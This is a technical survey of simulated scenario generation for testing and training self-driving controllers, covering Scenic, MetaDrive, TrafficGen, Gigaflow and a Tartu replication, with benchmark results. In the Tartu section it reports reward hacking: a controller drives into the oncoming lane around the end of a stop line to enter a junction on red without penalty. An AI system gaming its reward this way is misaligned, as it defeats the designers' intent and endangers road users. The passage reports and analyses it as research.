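The benchmark has 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents. For the common ones, a program generates Scenic code from a list of manoeuvres and relative positions, such as "ahead" or "in the opposing lane". With three surrounding agents, there are more than a million combinations, so Chang and colleagues needed a way to pick a few that represent the rest.

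A short row of symbols represents each scenario. For example, [3, A, 1, C, 2] means that the ego agent turns right, a car ahead of it goes straight on, and a car in the faster lane turns left. The distance between two scenarios is the number of positions in which their rows differ, with the other agents matched up in the order that gives the fewest differences. The selection starts with one scenario and repeatedly adds whichever one is farthest from everything already chosen.

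The team did this twice, choosing 100 of 1,616 scenarios with two other vehicles and 100 of 3,232 with two other vehicles and a pedestrian. In both sets, every scenario left out differs from some chosen one in at most two of five positions. This covers the list of manoeuvres well, but changing two positions can replace going straight on with turning left and also put a car in a different place, which makes it a different test. The 200 scenarios contain only two agent mixes, and the generator offers only cars and pedestrians as agents.

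The near-accidents come from reports that companies testing self-driving cars filed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles. Chang and colleagues condensed each report to a paragraph and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turn it into a Scenic program, guided by a few worked examples. This took about 30 seconds per program, and most programs needed only small manual corrections.

### What the tested controllers got wrong

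Chang and colleagues tested a rule-based controller that follows a given path and a controller trained by reinforcement learning. They ran both in MetaDrive, one of the simulators that Scenic can run scenes in, and used VerifAI's bandit method to choose 30 sets of values per scenario. The table shows the share of runs that violated at least one objective and the average error value on the scale from 0 to 1. It groups the scenarios by whether they include vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

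| Scenarios | Controller | Runs with a violation | Average error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, without vulnerable users | Rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| | Learned | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with vulnerable users | Rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| | Learned | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, without vulnerable users | Rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| | Learned | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable users | Rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 |
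| | Learned | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The share of runs with a violation is not very informative, because a jerky stop counts as a violation just as a crash does. The error values distinguish the controllers better. Both controllers have low errors in common scenarios, which suggests most of their violations there were of low-ranked objectives. In near-accidents without vulnerable users, the rule-based controller's average error of 0.470 is close to what a single violation of a top-ranked objective would give. The learned controller did much better there, perhaps because it could leave its path to avoid a crash while the rule-based one kept to its path.

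Two runs of one program show why counting failures is not enough. In both, as in the program above, the ego agent was going straight and an oncoming car was turning left. In one run the ego agent failed to yield and hit the other car. In the other it swerved and avoided the collision, but left the road and crossed to the wrong side.

### Does LogiCity vary the agent mix more easily?

*LogiCity* names Scenic as the simulator closest to it and argues that its own first-order rules produce many cities with distinct agent mixes "more easily". The paper reports no measurement to support this, and its experiments compare learning methods within LogiCity. None of the Scenic studies described here compares the two systems either. *LogiCity* also describes Scenic as a system for specifying scenarios in linear temporal logic, but conditions over time are only one part of the Scenic language, which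 deals mostly with positions and probabilities.

One Scenic program can vary the number and kinds of agents, but with restrictions. Outside behaviours, Scenic does not allow a branch to depend on a random value, because this keeps sampling efficient. An author therefore cannot write "draw a number, and if it is above 0.5, add an ambulance". There are three ways around this:

- **Random models.** An author can place ten vehicles and let each be a car, a bus or an ambulance at random. That gives 66 possible mixes from one short program. The total stays at ten, however, and a vehicle cannot become a pedestrian this way.
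- **Random events.** The statement `do choose` picks one of several smaller scenarios, each with its own agents. An author might give a driver who runs a red light twice the weight of a jaywalker or a parked car. Scenic leaves out any option that does not fit the place, such as a parked car on a road without a shoulder, and the red-light driver's chance then rises from one half to two thirds.
- **A separate script.** A program outside Scenic can write a new Scenic program for every mix, as Chang and colleagues' generator does for manoeuvres.

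LogiCity's main advantage is probably that, once the agents are in place, its general rules make other drivers react to a new ambulance without further work. In Scenic, the author has to give each agent a behaviour, and a car will make way for the ambulance only if its behaviour includes doing so. But a LogiCity user first has to write a complete set of rules that never conflict. A fair test would have people build the same hundred mixes in both systems and compare the hours spent and the number of simulations that ran as intended.

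### Language models that write Scenic programs

A language model that could write the behaviours would remove much of that extra work. *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 30 plain-English descriptions, from static scenes to drives with several interacting cars. Given only the description, GPT-4o wrote no Scenic programs that compiled. With three similar examples from a library, 67% of its programs compiled. When the prompt also contained reasoning steps and notes on Scenic, 87% compiled and 70% produced a simulation.

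Eleven researchers then watched and scored the simulations from five of the models. GPT-4o came first with 52.8 out of 100, while the human-written reference programs scored 93.8. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, reached 88% of GPT-4o's score. The five models' combined score fell from 337 of 500 points on easy scenes to 120 on hard ones.

Running without errors is a poor sign that a program is correct, since even a file of only comments compiles. The smallest of the five models, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, produced more running simulations than Claude Sonnet 4 but often left out vehicles that the description mentioned or added others. For a test of agent mixes, that mistake is worse than a program that fails to run, because the tester may not notice it. Automatic measures of similarity to a reference program tracked the experts' scores well when averaged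 over a set of programs but only weakly for individual programs, so a person still has to check each scene. All these models are at least a year old, and current ones probably do considerably better.

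## MetaDrive: road networks assembled from blocks

MetaDrive generates the streets as well as the traffic. It joins standard pieces of road, such as curves, ramps and roundabouts, into a new layout for each scenario and then adds vehicles. By contrast, the Scenic program shown earlier had to pick a junction in one of CARLA's hand-built towns, and LogiCity's agents probably move over the same grid in every city. Quanyi Li, Peng and colleagues introduced the first version, PGDrive, in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (2020). The same group extended it in *MetaDrive* (2021) and argued that CARLA's ten or so towns were too few, because a neural network easily memorises a fixed set of training scenes.

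### How the program joins blocks

The 2020 version has seven types of block: straight road, curve, ramp, fork, roundabout, T-junction and four-way junction. Each type has its own adjustable values, such as length, curvature, radius or number of lanes. Each also has sockets, which are short road ends where another block can attach. A T-junction has three sockets and a roundabout has four.

The user sets the number of blocks, n, and the number of attempts allowed at each stage, T. The algorithm, Block Incremental Generation, then works as follows:

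1. It picks one of the seven block types, each with equal probability.
2. It draws random values for that block, for example a curve's radius.
3. It picks a socket on the new block and a free one on the existing network, and rotates the new block until the two line up.
4. It checks whether any lane of the new block crosses the existing network. If none does, the block stays. If one does, the program discards the block and returns to step 1.
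5. If T attempts in a row fail, it removes the block it placed last and tries a different one there.
6. It stops when the network has n blocks.

Step 5 prevents the program from getting stuck. If a tight curve bends back so sharply that any next block would run into the roundabout behind it, the program replaces the curve with another block and keeps the rest of the map.

With seven block types, a three-block map has 7³ = 343 possible type sequences and a five-block map has 16,807, before any length or radius varies. The overlap check probably makes some sequences rarer than others, since a large roundabout is harder to fit than a short straight. Each new block attaches at one socket and must not touch the rest, so the network branches like a tree. This limits realism, because there is only one route between any two points, apart from the two ways round a roundabout, and no map contains a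 city block that a driver can circle.

A user can also fix the order of the block types and let only their shapes vary. In MetaDrive's documentation page *Environments*, for example, the string "XCO" stands for a four-way junction, a curve and a roundabout.

### Traffic and the car-following rule

Once the roads are in place, the program scatters vehicles over them. It chooses each one's type, target speed, starting point, destination and temperament (aggressive or conservative) at random. The user controls how many there are through the traffic density, D, which Li and colleagues define as vehicles per lane per 10 metres. The program fills

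D · L · X / 10

starting points, where L is the total length of road in metres and X the average number of lanes. A network with 300 metres of three-lane road gets 9 vehicles at a density of 0.1 and 36 at 0.4. On ten sample maps, MetaDrive's documentation counts an average of 8.0 vehicles at 0.1 and 43.4 at 0.5.

The vehicles keep their distance with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the formula that also moves nuPlan's cars. In the model's standard form, the gap s\* that a car tries to keep is

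s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here s₀ is the distance the car keeps when standing still, v its speed, T its desired time gap to the vehicle ahead (not the T of the road algorithm), Δv the speed at which it is closing in, a its maximum acceleration and b its comfortable braking deceleration. With s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.5 seconds, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², a car at 15 m/s behind another at the same speed has a desired gap of 2 + 22.5 = 24.5 metres. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, Δv is 15 m/s and the desired gap grows to about 104 metres, so the car begins to brake early and gently. A tester can make traffic more aggressive by lowering T. At 0.8 seconds, the 24.5-metre gap shrinks to 14 metres.

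MetaDrive's traffic cars have an emergency stop and a separate rule for changing lanes, which nuPlan's cars lack. The simulated drivers still never get distracted, and a controller may learn to cut in front of other cars because the car behind always brakes.

MetaDrive has two main ways to start traffic. In respawn mode, vehicles drive from the beginning, and each one that finishes its trip starts another, which keeps the density steady. In trigger mode, the current default, vehicles start driving when the ego agent comes near, which produces more encounters per minute.

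All the agents are vehicles, and Li and colleagues list the absence of pedestrians and cyclists from generated scenes as a limitation. A tester can change the number and type of vehicles and scatter cones and broken-down cars, but cannot generate scenes with children walking to school or cyclists in a bicycle lane.

### What a random seed changes

The same seed always gives the same scene. A different seed changes which block types appear, their shapes and how they connect, along with the vehicles' types, positions, speeds and destinations. MetaDrive can also vary the lanes and the ego vehicle. In a sample of 50 maps, the roads had two or three lanes, every map had a different lane width, and the controller had to drive five models of car. The seed does not change the list of available block types, the traffic density or the car-following formula, and it never adds pedestrians.

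PGDrive's *Environment Configuration* describes a setting that makes traffic independent of the map's seed. When it is off, a map always has the same traffic. Turning it on varies the traffic on the same streets, so a tester can find out whether a controller failed because of the junction or the cars in it.

Researchers separate training from testing by giving each its own range of seeds. The documentation's example trains on seeds 1000 to 1999 and tests on 0 to 199. This is easy to get wrong. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained controllers with a warning signal from a model that rates camera images for danger, and tested them on seeds 10,000 to 10,019. By their account, MetaDrive divides the seed by the number of maps in the pool and uses the remainder as the map's number. With a pool of 100, their test seeds selected maps 0 to 19, which were among the training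 maps. About 40% of drives were catastrophic, meaning they had more than four times the permitted collision cost, both with and without the warning signal. After they enlarged the pool to 10,000, the rates on medium-difficulty maps were 26% with the signal and 41% without it.

They attribute the new difference to test maps that the controllers had never seen, but their formula does not support this. Dividing 10,000 by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of 0, so the same seeds would still select maps 0 to 19. Because the controllers now drew on 10,000 training maps instead of 100, they would have trained on any particular test map rarely or never. The improvement may therefore come as much from more varied training as from a cleaner test. Using separate seed ranges for training and testing, as in the documentation's example, avoids the problem. Users also need to set the pool size themselves,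 since MetaDrive's *Configuration* lists a default of one map.

### Success against the number of maps

In their 2020 paper, Li and colleagues tested how many generated maps a controller needs to train on before it can drive on new ones. They built seven training sets with between 1 and 1,000 scenes and tested every controller on the same unseen scenes. They used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and repeated each run five times. They capped training at 10 million steps for PPO and 1 million for SAC regardless of the set's size, so a larger set gave a controller more varied scenes without more practice.

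Controllers trained on a single map did well there and much worse elsewhere. The share of drives that reached the destination on test maps rose steadily with the number of training maps, and cars crashed or left the road less often. With the largest training sets, this success rate was about the same on test and training maps, partly because it fell on the training maps as they became more varied. Li and colleagues published these results as curves, and the 2021 paper repeated the experiment with the same outcome.

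Two smaller experiments in the 2020 paper changed what the maps contained:

| What differed in training | Option A | Option B | Tested on | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Fixed at 0.1 | Varied between 0 and 0.4 | Densities up to 0.6 | B |
| Number of blocks per map | 300 maps of one block | 100 maps of three blocks | Unseen maps of three blocks | B |

MetaDrive's density experiment is its closest test of a held-out agent mix. Controllers trained on varied traffic densities did better than the comparison group at every density tested, including 0.5 and 0.6, which neither group had seen in training. This is good evidence that variety helps a little way beyond the training range, but the experiment varied only the number of vehicles, and the step from 0.4 to 0.6 is short.

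In the block experiment, each group of controllers trained on 300 blocks in total, and the groups differed only in whether those blocks were joined together. A controller trained on single blocks has never entered a roundabout at the speed it left a curve, or met a queue that began at the next junction. Both groups learned to drive their own training maps, but the single-block controllers did worse on joined maps. The result is similar to LogiCity's, where controllers that had met each kind of agent in training failed on new combinations.

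*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) later measured the benefit of training on more scenes, though its street maps and starting positions came from recordings instead of blocks. Its controllers learned by self-play on 10 to 50,000 scenarios. When driving among copies of themselves, they caused a collision in 14% of cases after training on 10 scenarios and in 0.5 to 1% after training on 50,000. Among vehicles that replayed human driving, their collision rate fell from 25.2% to 2%. When the researchers also kept the controllers close to a model of 30 minutes of human driving, the rate at which the controllers caused collisions in replayed traffic fell from 14% to 0.7%.

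The number of training scenes needed depends on how much they differ from one another. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, which ran a similar test on video games earlier, found a sizeable gap between training and test performance in randomly generated mazes even after training on 20,000 of them. MetaDrive's gap closed by 1,000 maps, which may mean that its controllers generalise well, or that maps made from a few joined blocks do not vary very much.

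### From generated maps to real streets

All of these MetaDrive tests generated their new maps by the same rules as the training maps. *TrafficGen* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2022), by a team that included several of MetaDrive's creators, presented a neural network that learns from recordings how to place and move vehicles on a real street map. To judge the network's value for training, the team trained controllers on four sets of 1,000 scenes each and tested them on 100 other scenes that Waymo had recorded on real streets, averaging the results over five runs.

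| Training scenes | Streets | Traffic | Success on real scenes | Collision cost per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Real | Recorded | 0.60 | 3.65 |
| TrafficGen | Real | Generated by the network | 0.62 | 3.01 |
| TrafficGen, more vehicles | Real | Generated by the network | 0.61 | 2.14 |
| MetaDrive's recipe | Joined blocks | Placed by rules | 0.31 | 2.82 |

Controllers trained on the generated maps reached their destination about half as often as those trained on recorded scenes. Feng and colleagues call this success rate "awful" and conclude that skills learned in such scenes do not carry over to real ones. The gap is far larger than the variation between runs, which was 0.04 for the generated maps and 0.11 for the recorded scenes. The MetaDrive controllers had a lower collision cost, but not necessarily because they drove more cautiously. A drive ended when the car left the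 drivable area, and a shorter drive leaves less time for collisions. Controllers trained on real scenes did not solve the task either, scoring only 0.60.

Because the paper also promotes a rival generator, it is useful to check a second source, an expanded version of the 2021 MetaDrive paper. Li and colleagues tested the controllers from their map-count experiment on 100 Waymo scenes. Training on more generated maps had greatly improved results on new generated maps, but it brought no improvement on the Waymo scenes. They then trained controllers on sets of 100 scenes, of which 0, 30, 50, 70 or 100% were real, and success on real scenes rose with the share of real training scenes.

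### Maps, traffic or drivers

The TrafficGen experiment narrows down the cause but doesn't settle it. The car-following formula is unlikely to be the cause, because IDM set the speed of the traffic in all four training sets. But the vehicles followed recorded or network-generated paths in the first three sets, whereas a lane-changing rule steered them in MetaDrive's own scenes.

The origin of the traffic does not matter much by itself either. Replacing recorded traffic with TrafficGen's on real streets left success unchanged. But TrafficGen learned from recordings where vehicles tend to be, while MetaDrive places them using rules that were not learned from recordings. The fourth set changed both the streets and the placement of vehicles, so either could account for the drop.

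Two further tests would separate them, one with rule-placed traffic on real streets and the other with TrafficGen's traffic on joined blocks. Later generators that use real maps come close to the first. For example, the TerraZero simulator of Wu and colleagues puts generated road users on recorded street maps.

*ScenarioNet* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) converted recordings from several companies into one format that MetaDrive can load. It then used a neural network to chart 1,000 scenes each from Waymo, nuPlan and a generated collection, placing similar scenes close together. The Waymo and nuPlan scenes largely overlapped, while the generated ones formed separate clusters. Only two generated scenes, both junctions, lay near the real ones. This suggests that a few blocks in a row do not reproduce the complexity of a real junction, though the vehicles may also contribute to the difference,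 since the chart reflects them as well as the streets.

The same paper compared controllers trained on 40,000 generated scenes with others trained on 40,000 nuPlan scenes from Boston, testing both on 5,000 unseen Boston scenes. The controllers trained on generated scenes again did worse, mostly because they ran out of time. They had not learned to drive fast and often waited until other vehicles were far away. The traffic settings may explain part of this. Li and colleagues filled the generated scenes with 15 vehicles per 100 metres, which on a three-lane road is a density of 0.5, five times the simulator's default. Training in near-constant congestion does little to teach a controller to drive fast. If so, lowering the density would remove some of the failures without any change to the blocks.

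Generated scenes still helped when combined with real ones: controllers trained on 20,000 of each had the highest success on the Boston test, ahead of those trained on 40,000 real scenes. Li and colleagues attribute this to bends, which occur in nearly every generated scene but in only about 20% of real ones. They say this is why the mixed group left the road least often. But the mixed group also trained for about 80 million steps, against 20 million for the others, so some of its lead may come from the extra training.

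In the experiment with 100 scenes, by contrast, every added real scene helped, probably because the training set was so much smaller. With only 100 scenes, each generated one replaces a real one that would have helped the controller a lot. With 20,000 real scenes already in the set, another 20,000 would mostly repeat the same straight roads, so scenes with bends help more.

### Other recipes since 2025

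Recent work has kept MetaDrive's simulation engine but replaced its recipe, as ScenicRules did with Scenic programs. *SceneStreamer* (2025) connects the engine to a model that generates traffic, and trains a controller in that traffic. After the controller has driven, the model uses its path to generate a new version of the scene around it. The traffic therefore adapts to how the controller currently drives, unlike traffic from a fixed list of seeds. MetaUrban, which generates three-dimensional cities, also uses block maps, with the same letters for block types and the same kind of seed range.

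In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) give a clearer test of whether a single generator can provide enough variety. They trained controllers for wheeled robots to navigate maps from four generators, which produce sparse obstacles, mazes, networks of paths, and layouts filled in by a pattern-matching algorithm. They then tested each controller on 1,000 maps from each generator. A controller trained only on sparse maps succeeded on 3.3% of the mazes, although it had practised on an endless supply of different maps. One trained on all four kinds averaged 91.5%.

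That average covers only the four kinds of map used in training, so it does not predict success on a new kind. When Jestel and colleagues moved their controllers to a real robot, the controllers handled a cluttered arena but still sometimes failed in a maze-like layout.

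## Gigaflow and the Tartu experiment: randomised drivers on a few maps

Unlike MetaDrive, which varies the streets and moves its traffic with one car-following formula, the Gigaflow simulator has only eight base maps but gives every road user its own size, handling and priorities. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built it at Apple and describe it in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia reported an attempt to repeat the approach on a map of their own city. Their controllers scored about 30 on the CARLA routes where Gigaflow's scores 93, and the team watched hundreds of failures to find out why.

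### How Gigaflow fills a city

The eight maps are CARLA towns with between 4 and 40 km of lanes each, 136 km in total. The program randomly stretches, skews and mirrors them to make 128 variants. A skewed town has junctions at new angles and bends with new radii, but its streets still connect in the same way.

For each simulated world, the program picks a random number of agents between 1 and 150. It places them one at a time by rejection sampling, because drawing all the positions at once would almost always cause a collision on a small map with more than a hundred vehicles. Each agent then gets a final goal on the map and up to three waypoints on the way there. Gigaflow runs 38,400 of these worlds in parallel.

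The program also draws the following quantities at random, the first five for each agent and the last two for each traffic light:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 to 7 m |
| Width | 0.8 to 3 m, but never more than the length |
| Response to throttle and steering | 0.8 to 1.25 times normal |
| Maximum acceleration | 1.7 to 3.75 m/s² |
| Top speed | 48 to 108 km/h |
| Red phase of a traffic light | Typically 0.3 to 10 seconds |
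| Green phase of a traffic light | Typically 1 to 10 seconds |

The program does not coordinate the traffic lights at a junction. It removes some lights, and in a fifth of all runs it switches off every light in the city. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that this variation makes up for the small number of maps, because the same junction can work in many different ways.

One neural network controls every agent, and agents range from the size of a pedestrian to the size of a small truck. The network receives the agent's dimensions as an input, so it drives differently depending on the agent's size. In one test, a narrow vehicle squeezed past an obstacle, a compact one made a U-turn, and a larger one made a three-point turn. The agent mix changes from world to world, but the agents differ only in size, handling and priorities. Gigaflow has no ambulances or police cars, and Wu and colleagues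 object that it moves pedestrians and trucks with the same model of vehicle motion.

### How one formula produces cautious and reckless drivers

Each agent earns a reward of 1 for every waypoint or goal it reaches. If it collides with something, it receives

R = −(α + 0.1·|v|)

Here v is the agent's speed in metres per second, and α is a weight between 0 and 3 that the program draws for each agent at the start of a run.

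Suppose two agents want to cross a busy road. Each can take a narrow gap now, at 5 m/s, or wait ten seconds for a wide one. Gigaflow reduces the value of future rewards by 0.1% per step of 0.3 seconds, so waiting ten seconds reduces the value of a goal worth 1 to about 0.967, a loss of 0.033. The collision penalty is 0.5 for an agent with α = 0 and 3.5 for an agent with α = 3. If the narrow gap carries a 3% risk of collision, the expected penalty for taking it is 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 for the first agent and 0.03 × 3.5 = 0.105 for the second. The loss from waiting is 0.033 for both, so the first agent goes and the second waits.

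By the same arithmetic, the first agent accepts a collision risk of up to 6.6% and the second only up to 0.9%. The calculation counts only the goal and the collision penalty. A crash may also prevent an agent from reaching later goals, which would make both agents more careful.

The network receives α as an input and learns what to do for every value in the range, so an engineer can later choose a cautious or a reckless driver by setting α, without scripting either. Agents cannot see one another's weights, so an agent that meets another at a junction has to be ready for both kinds.

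The speed term limits how reckless a driver can become. At 1 m/s, the two agents' collision penalties would be 0.1 and 3.1, a ratio of 31, but at 20 m/s they would be 2 and 5, a ratio of 2.5. Drivers should therefore differ most in slow, crowded traffic and least on fast roads.

Gigaflow varies twelve such reward settings, including the penalties for running a red light, braking hard and driving against the traffic. To find out which changed behaviour most, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drove nuPlan scenes with 200 random settings and grouped the resulting paths. The agent's preferred position within its lane had the strongest influence, followed by how close it had to come to a waypoint. The collision weight was not among the top six. This is plausible for short, ordinary scenes, where a skilled driver can usually avoid a collision without giving up other rewards, whatever the penalty.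 But it also means that much of the variety in this traffic is in driving style, not in how dangerously the agents drive.

Sisask and colleagues measured the effect on collisions in their own simulation, where the penalty is −C·(1 + 0.1v) and C lies between 0 and 1. Pairs in which both vehicles had a C below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one vehicle had such a low weight in 19% of pairs but 49% of collisions. Agents with a very low weight for leaving the road hit the road edge more often, but those with a weight above about 0.25 all avoided it equally well. These were three quarters of the agents, and their weights differed by up to a factor of four.

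The same method gives testers several kinds of traffic from one network. The aggressive and cautious drivers that Distelzweig and colleagues used against PDM-Closed are a single self-play controller with different reward weights, and other weights can produce more styles without further training.

Gigaflow scripts two kinds of faulty driver. Up to 5% of agents sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. The network's input does not indicate when it is driving one of these agents, and the program leaves their experience out of the training data. Other agents therefore learn to survive mistakes that no choice of reward weights would produce.

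### Training scale and three million kilometres between incidents

A full training run has a trillion steps, each covering one agent's movement over 0.3 seconds. The run adds up to 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, and takes just under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). At the reported price of under $5 per million km, it costs less than $8,000. Most of the driving soon becomes routine, so the program discards about 80% of the steps and keeps those whose outcome was clearly better or worse than the network predicted. This more than doubled the training speed.

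After training, Gigaflow's agents drove among themselves for an average of 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, and that one study of San Francisco found a crash every 24,800 km.

The comparison with people is loose, because the team made this test much easier than training. The test used 50 agents per world, all with weights that put safety first. The team removed the random disturbances to their movement, restored regular traffic lights, let agents decide 15 times a second instead of about three, and made every vehicle seem 10 cm larger on each side. The agents were also copies of one another, on the kind of map they had trained on. The figure therefore measures how well careful copies of one driver drive together.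 This is useful for simulated traffic, because a tester who adds another controller can be fairly sure that the background cars will not crash by themselves, but it does not predict how often that controller would crash among people.

### Scores on benchmarks it had not trained on

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained controller zero-shot, meaning without further training, on CARLA, nuPlan, Waymax and the 2023 edition of the WOSAC realism test. Waymax is a simulator that starts from Waymo's recordings.

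| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best rival in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA Longest6 | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan val14 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax (the team's own score) | 99.16 | At most 94.3 |
| WOSAC 2023 | 0.619 | 0.659 |

The CARLA results provide little evidence of how Gigaflow handles unfamiliar streets, because it trained on variants of CARLA's own maps, though they do involve unfamiliar traffic and scripted events. The nuPlan and Waymax results are stronger evidence, since the streets and the other drivers were both new and the streets came from real cities. Mirrored training maps probably helped with Singapore's left-hand traffic.

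Many of the remaining collisions were hard to avoid. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched all 15 in nuPlan and judged that the controller caused none of them. In nine, the scene began in an impossible state or an object appeared inside the car. In four, a pedestrian following a recorded path walked into the car, and in two, another vehicle ran a red light. They judged five of the 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes to be avoidable. They were judging their own system, but they published videos of the failures so that others can check.

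Gigaflow scored 0.619 on WOSAC without using any human data. That is a little over halfway between agents that never move (0.501) and recorded human drivers (0.722). However, the learned controller moved only the vehicles and bicycles, while a simple script moved the pedestrians.

These benchmarks replace the other drivers' programs and the streets, but none of them tests a held-out agent mix, such as one with twice the share of pedestrians.

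### The same idea on the streets of Tartu

Sisask and colleagues want to drive a real car in Tartu, so they trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes, including roundabouts, small residential streets and junctions with up to 16 incoming lanes. For each run, the program picks a square of 200 by 200 metres and places 32 agents in it, at least 15 metres apart and ranging in size from a bicycle to a bus. Most start out driving and the rest are parked. The program adds up to 48 stationary vehicles near the roadside and pedestrians who cross along fixed paths. A run lasts 20 to 40 seconds, and in half of the runs all traffic lights are off.

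The team trained two networks of similar size, a Deep Sets network and a Transformer. The Deep Sets network summarises the surrounding objects by keeping the largest value of each learned feature, while the Transformer can relate every object in view to every other.

| | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Streets | Eight synthetic towns, 136 km of lanes, 128 variants | One real city, 436 km of lanes |
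| Size of the network | About 6 million parameters | About 0.6 million |
| Driving experience | 9,500 years | 630 years (Deep Sets), 57 years (Transformer) |
| Decisions during training | 1 trillion | About 200 billion and 18 billion |
| Steering and acceleration response | Varied, and the agent knows its own values | Varied, and hidden from the agent |

The decision counts for Tartu are based on its shorter step of 0.1 seconds. Gigaflow trained on 5 times as many decisions as the Deep Sets controller and about 55 times as many as the Transformer.

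The team added the hidden quantities to fix two problems. In early experiments, agents took sharp curves at speeds that no real car could manage, so the team gave each vehicle a random friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3, which makes a vehicle run wide if it enters a bend too fast. The team also multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1. This second change made driving in CARLA possible, because a controller whose steering commands are always executed exactly has no need to learn to correct errors.

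### Why the Tartu controllers scored 30 and 29

For the tests, Sisask and colleagues set the reward weights to their most careful values.

| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax | 93.61 | 96.35 | 99.16 |

The Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line. Yield signs are far more common in the city, so Sisask and colleagues treated every line as a yield sign and gave no penalty for crossing one. CARLA does penalise a missed stop sign. The team watched 117 of these violations. In 62% of them there was nobody the car needed to yield to, in 24% the car yielded but stopped before or after the line, and in 14% it created a dangerous situation. Most of these violations therefore reflect the difference between the two rules. It is unclear how Gigaflow learned to stop,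 because its paper mentions a penalty for running stop signs in one place and describes only a red-light penalty in another.

Of 110 red-light violations by the Transformer, about 84% occurred after the car had crossed the line, while the light was changing. Tartu's simulation penalises a car that touches the line while the light is red, but CARLA also penalises one that has crossed the line and not fully entered the junction.

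The other 16% are cases of reward hacking, in which a controller earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. A stop line in the simulation spans only the lane that leads into the junction, so the car moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and entered on red without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues do not know why Gigaflow incurred almost no red-light violations, since as far as they can tell it models lights in much the same way. They propose a further penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

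When the controller overtook a vehicle and met oncoming traffic, both cars braked in time, but then neither gave way. If the controller had been driving both cars, one would presumably have resolved the standoff, but CARLA's scripted cars just wait. The controller's car got stuck in 17% of the scenarios, either in this way or by stopping in the middle of a tight turn. The team suspects that such turns were unfamiliar because its controllers had never trained on CARLA's maps. In 45% of the scenarios the car left its route, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint.

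The controllers avoided crashes better than their CARLA scores suggest. The Transformer collided with vehicles and pedestrians at broadly similar rates to Gigaflow, and lost most of its points to rule violations and unfinished routes. Their scores are closer on Waymax, which ignores traffic lights and signs in its scoring. Even there, the Transformer collided in 2.20% of scenes and Gigaflow in 0.43%, and about a third of the failures the team inspected involved the car hitting the edge of the road.

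Sisask and colleagues then tested which traffic rules the Transformer had learned without a specific reward. It chose lanes well, failing once in 128 turns that began in the wrong lane. It stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When pedestrians were already walking, it yielded in 85% of cases, usually by passing behind them.

Junctions gave the clearest evidence of a private convention. The team sent two copies towards 63 junctions and roundabouts, one on the main road and one behind a yield line, timed to collide if neither reacted. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, and hiding the yield lines changed the outcome only once. The copies had found a reliable way to settle who goes first that hardly depended on the yield lines. A human driver on the side road would wait for the other car to pass. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play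 and a pinch of human data* describes such habits as effective but "alien".

### Varied drivers or varied maps

Random reward weights cannot explain the gap between the two systems, because both used them. A shortage of road cannot explain it either, because Tartu had three times Gigaflow's total lane length. More plausible explanations are that Gigaflow trained on far more driving, included CARLA's streets in its training and used rewards closer to CARLA's rules. Network size may matter less than it seems. In preliminary trials, Sisask and colleagues found that larger networks drove about as well as small ones, though they trained for only 8 to 10 days on one GPU and still list larger models among the likely remedies.

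Gigaflow's nuPlan and Waymax scores are good evidence that a controller can learn to drive on real streets by training on a handful of synthetic towns. Wu and colleagues found something similar in their own simulator, which also randomises vehicles and rewards. A controller trained on five CARLA towns scored 0.720 for realism across several real datasets, and one trained on Waymo's hundreds of thousands of scenes scored 0.731.

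Gigaflow's agents also see more variety than the number of maps suggests. An agent observes only the road around it, and during training the program randomly hides 40% of the nearby road-edge points and half of the lane points. A 40-km town provides many more such views than one of MetaDrive's three-block maps. This may be why MetaDrive's controllers needed hundreds of maps and Gigaflow's needed eight.

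Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) did the opposite in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*. They gave all agents the same fixed reward and varied the scenes, using between 100 and 100,000 Waymo recordings. With 10,000 or more training scenes, they found no significant difference in performance between training and test scenes. On 10,000 unseen scenes, 99.81% of agents reached their goal and 0.44% collided. The network had only about 50,000 parameters and trained for a day on one GPU.

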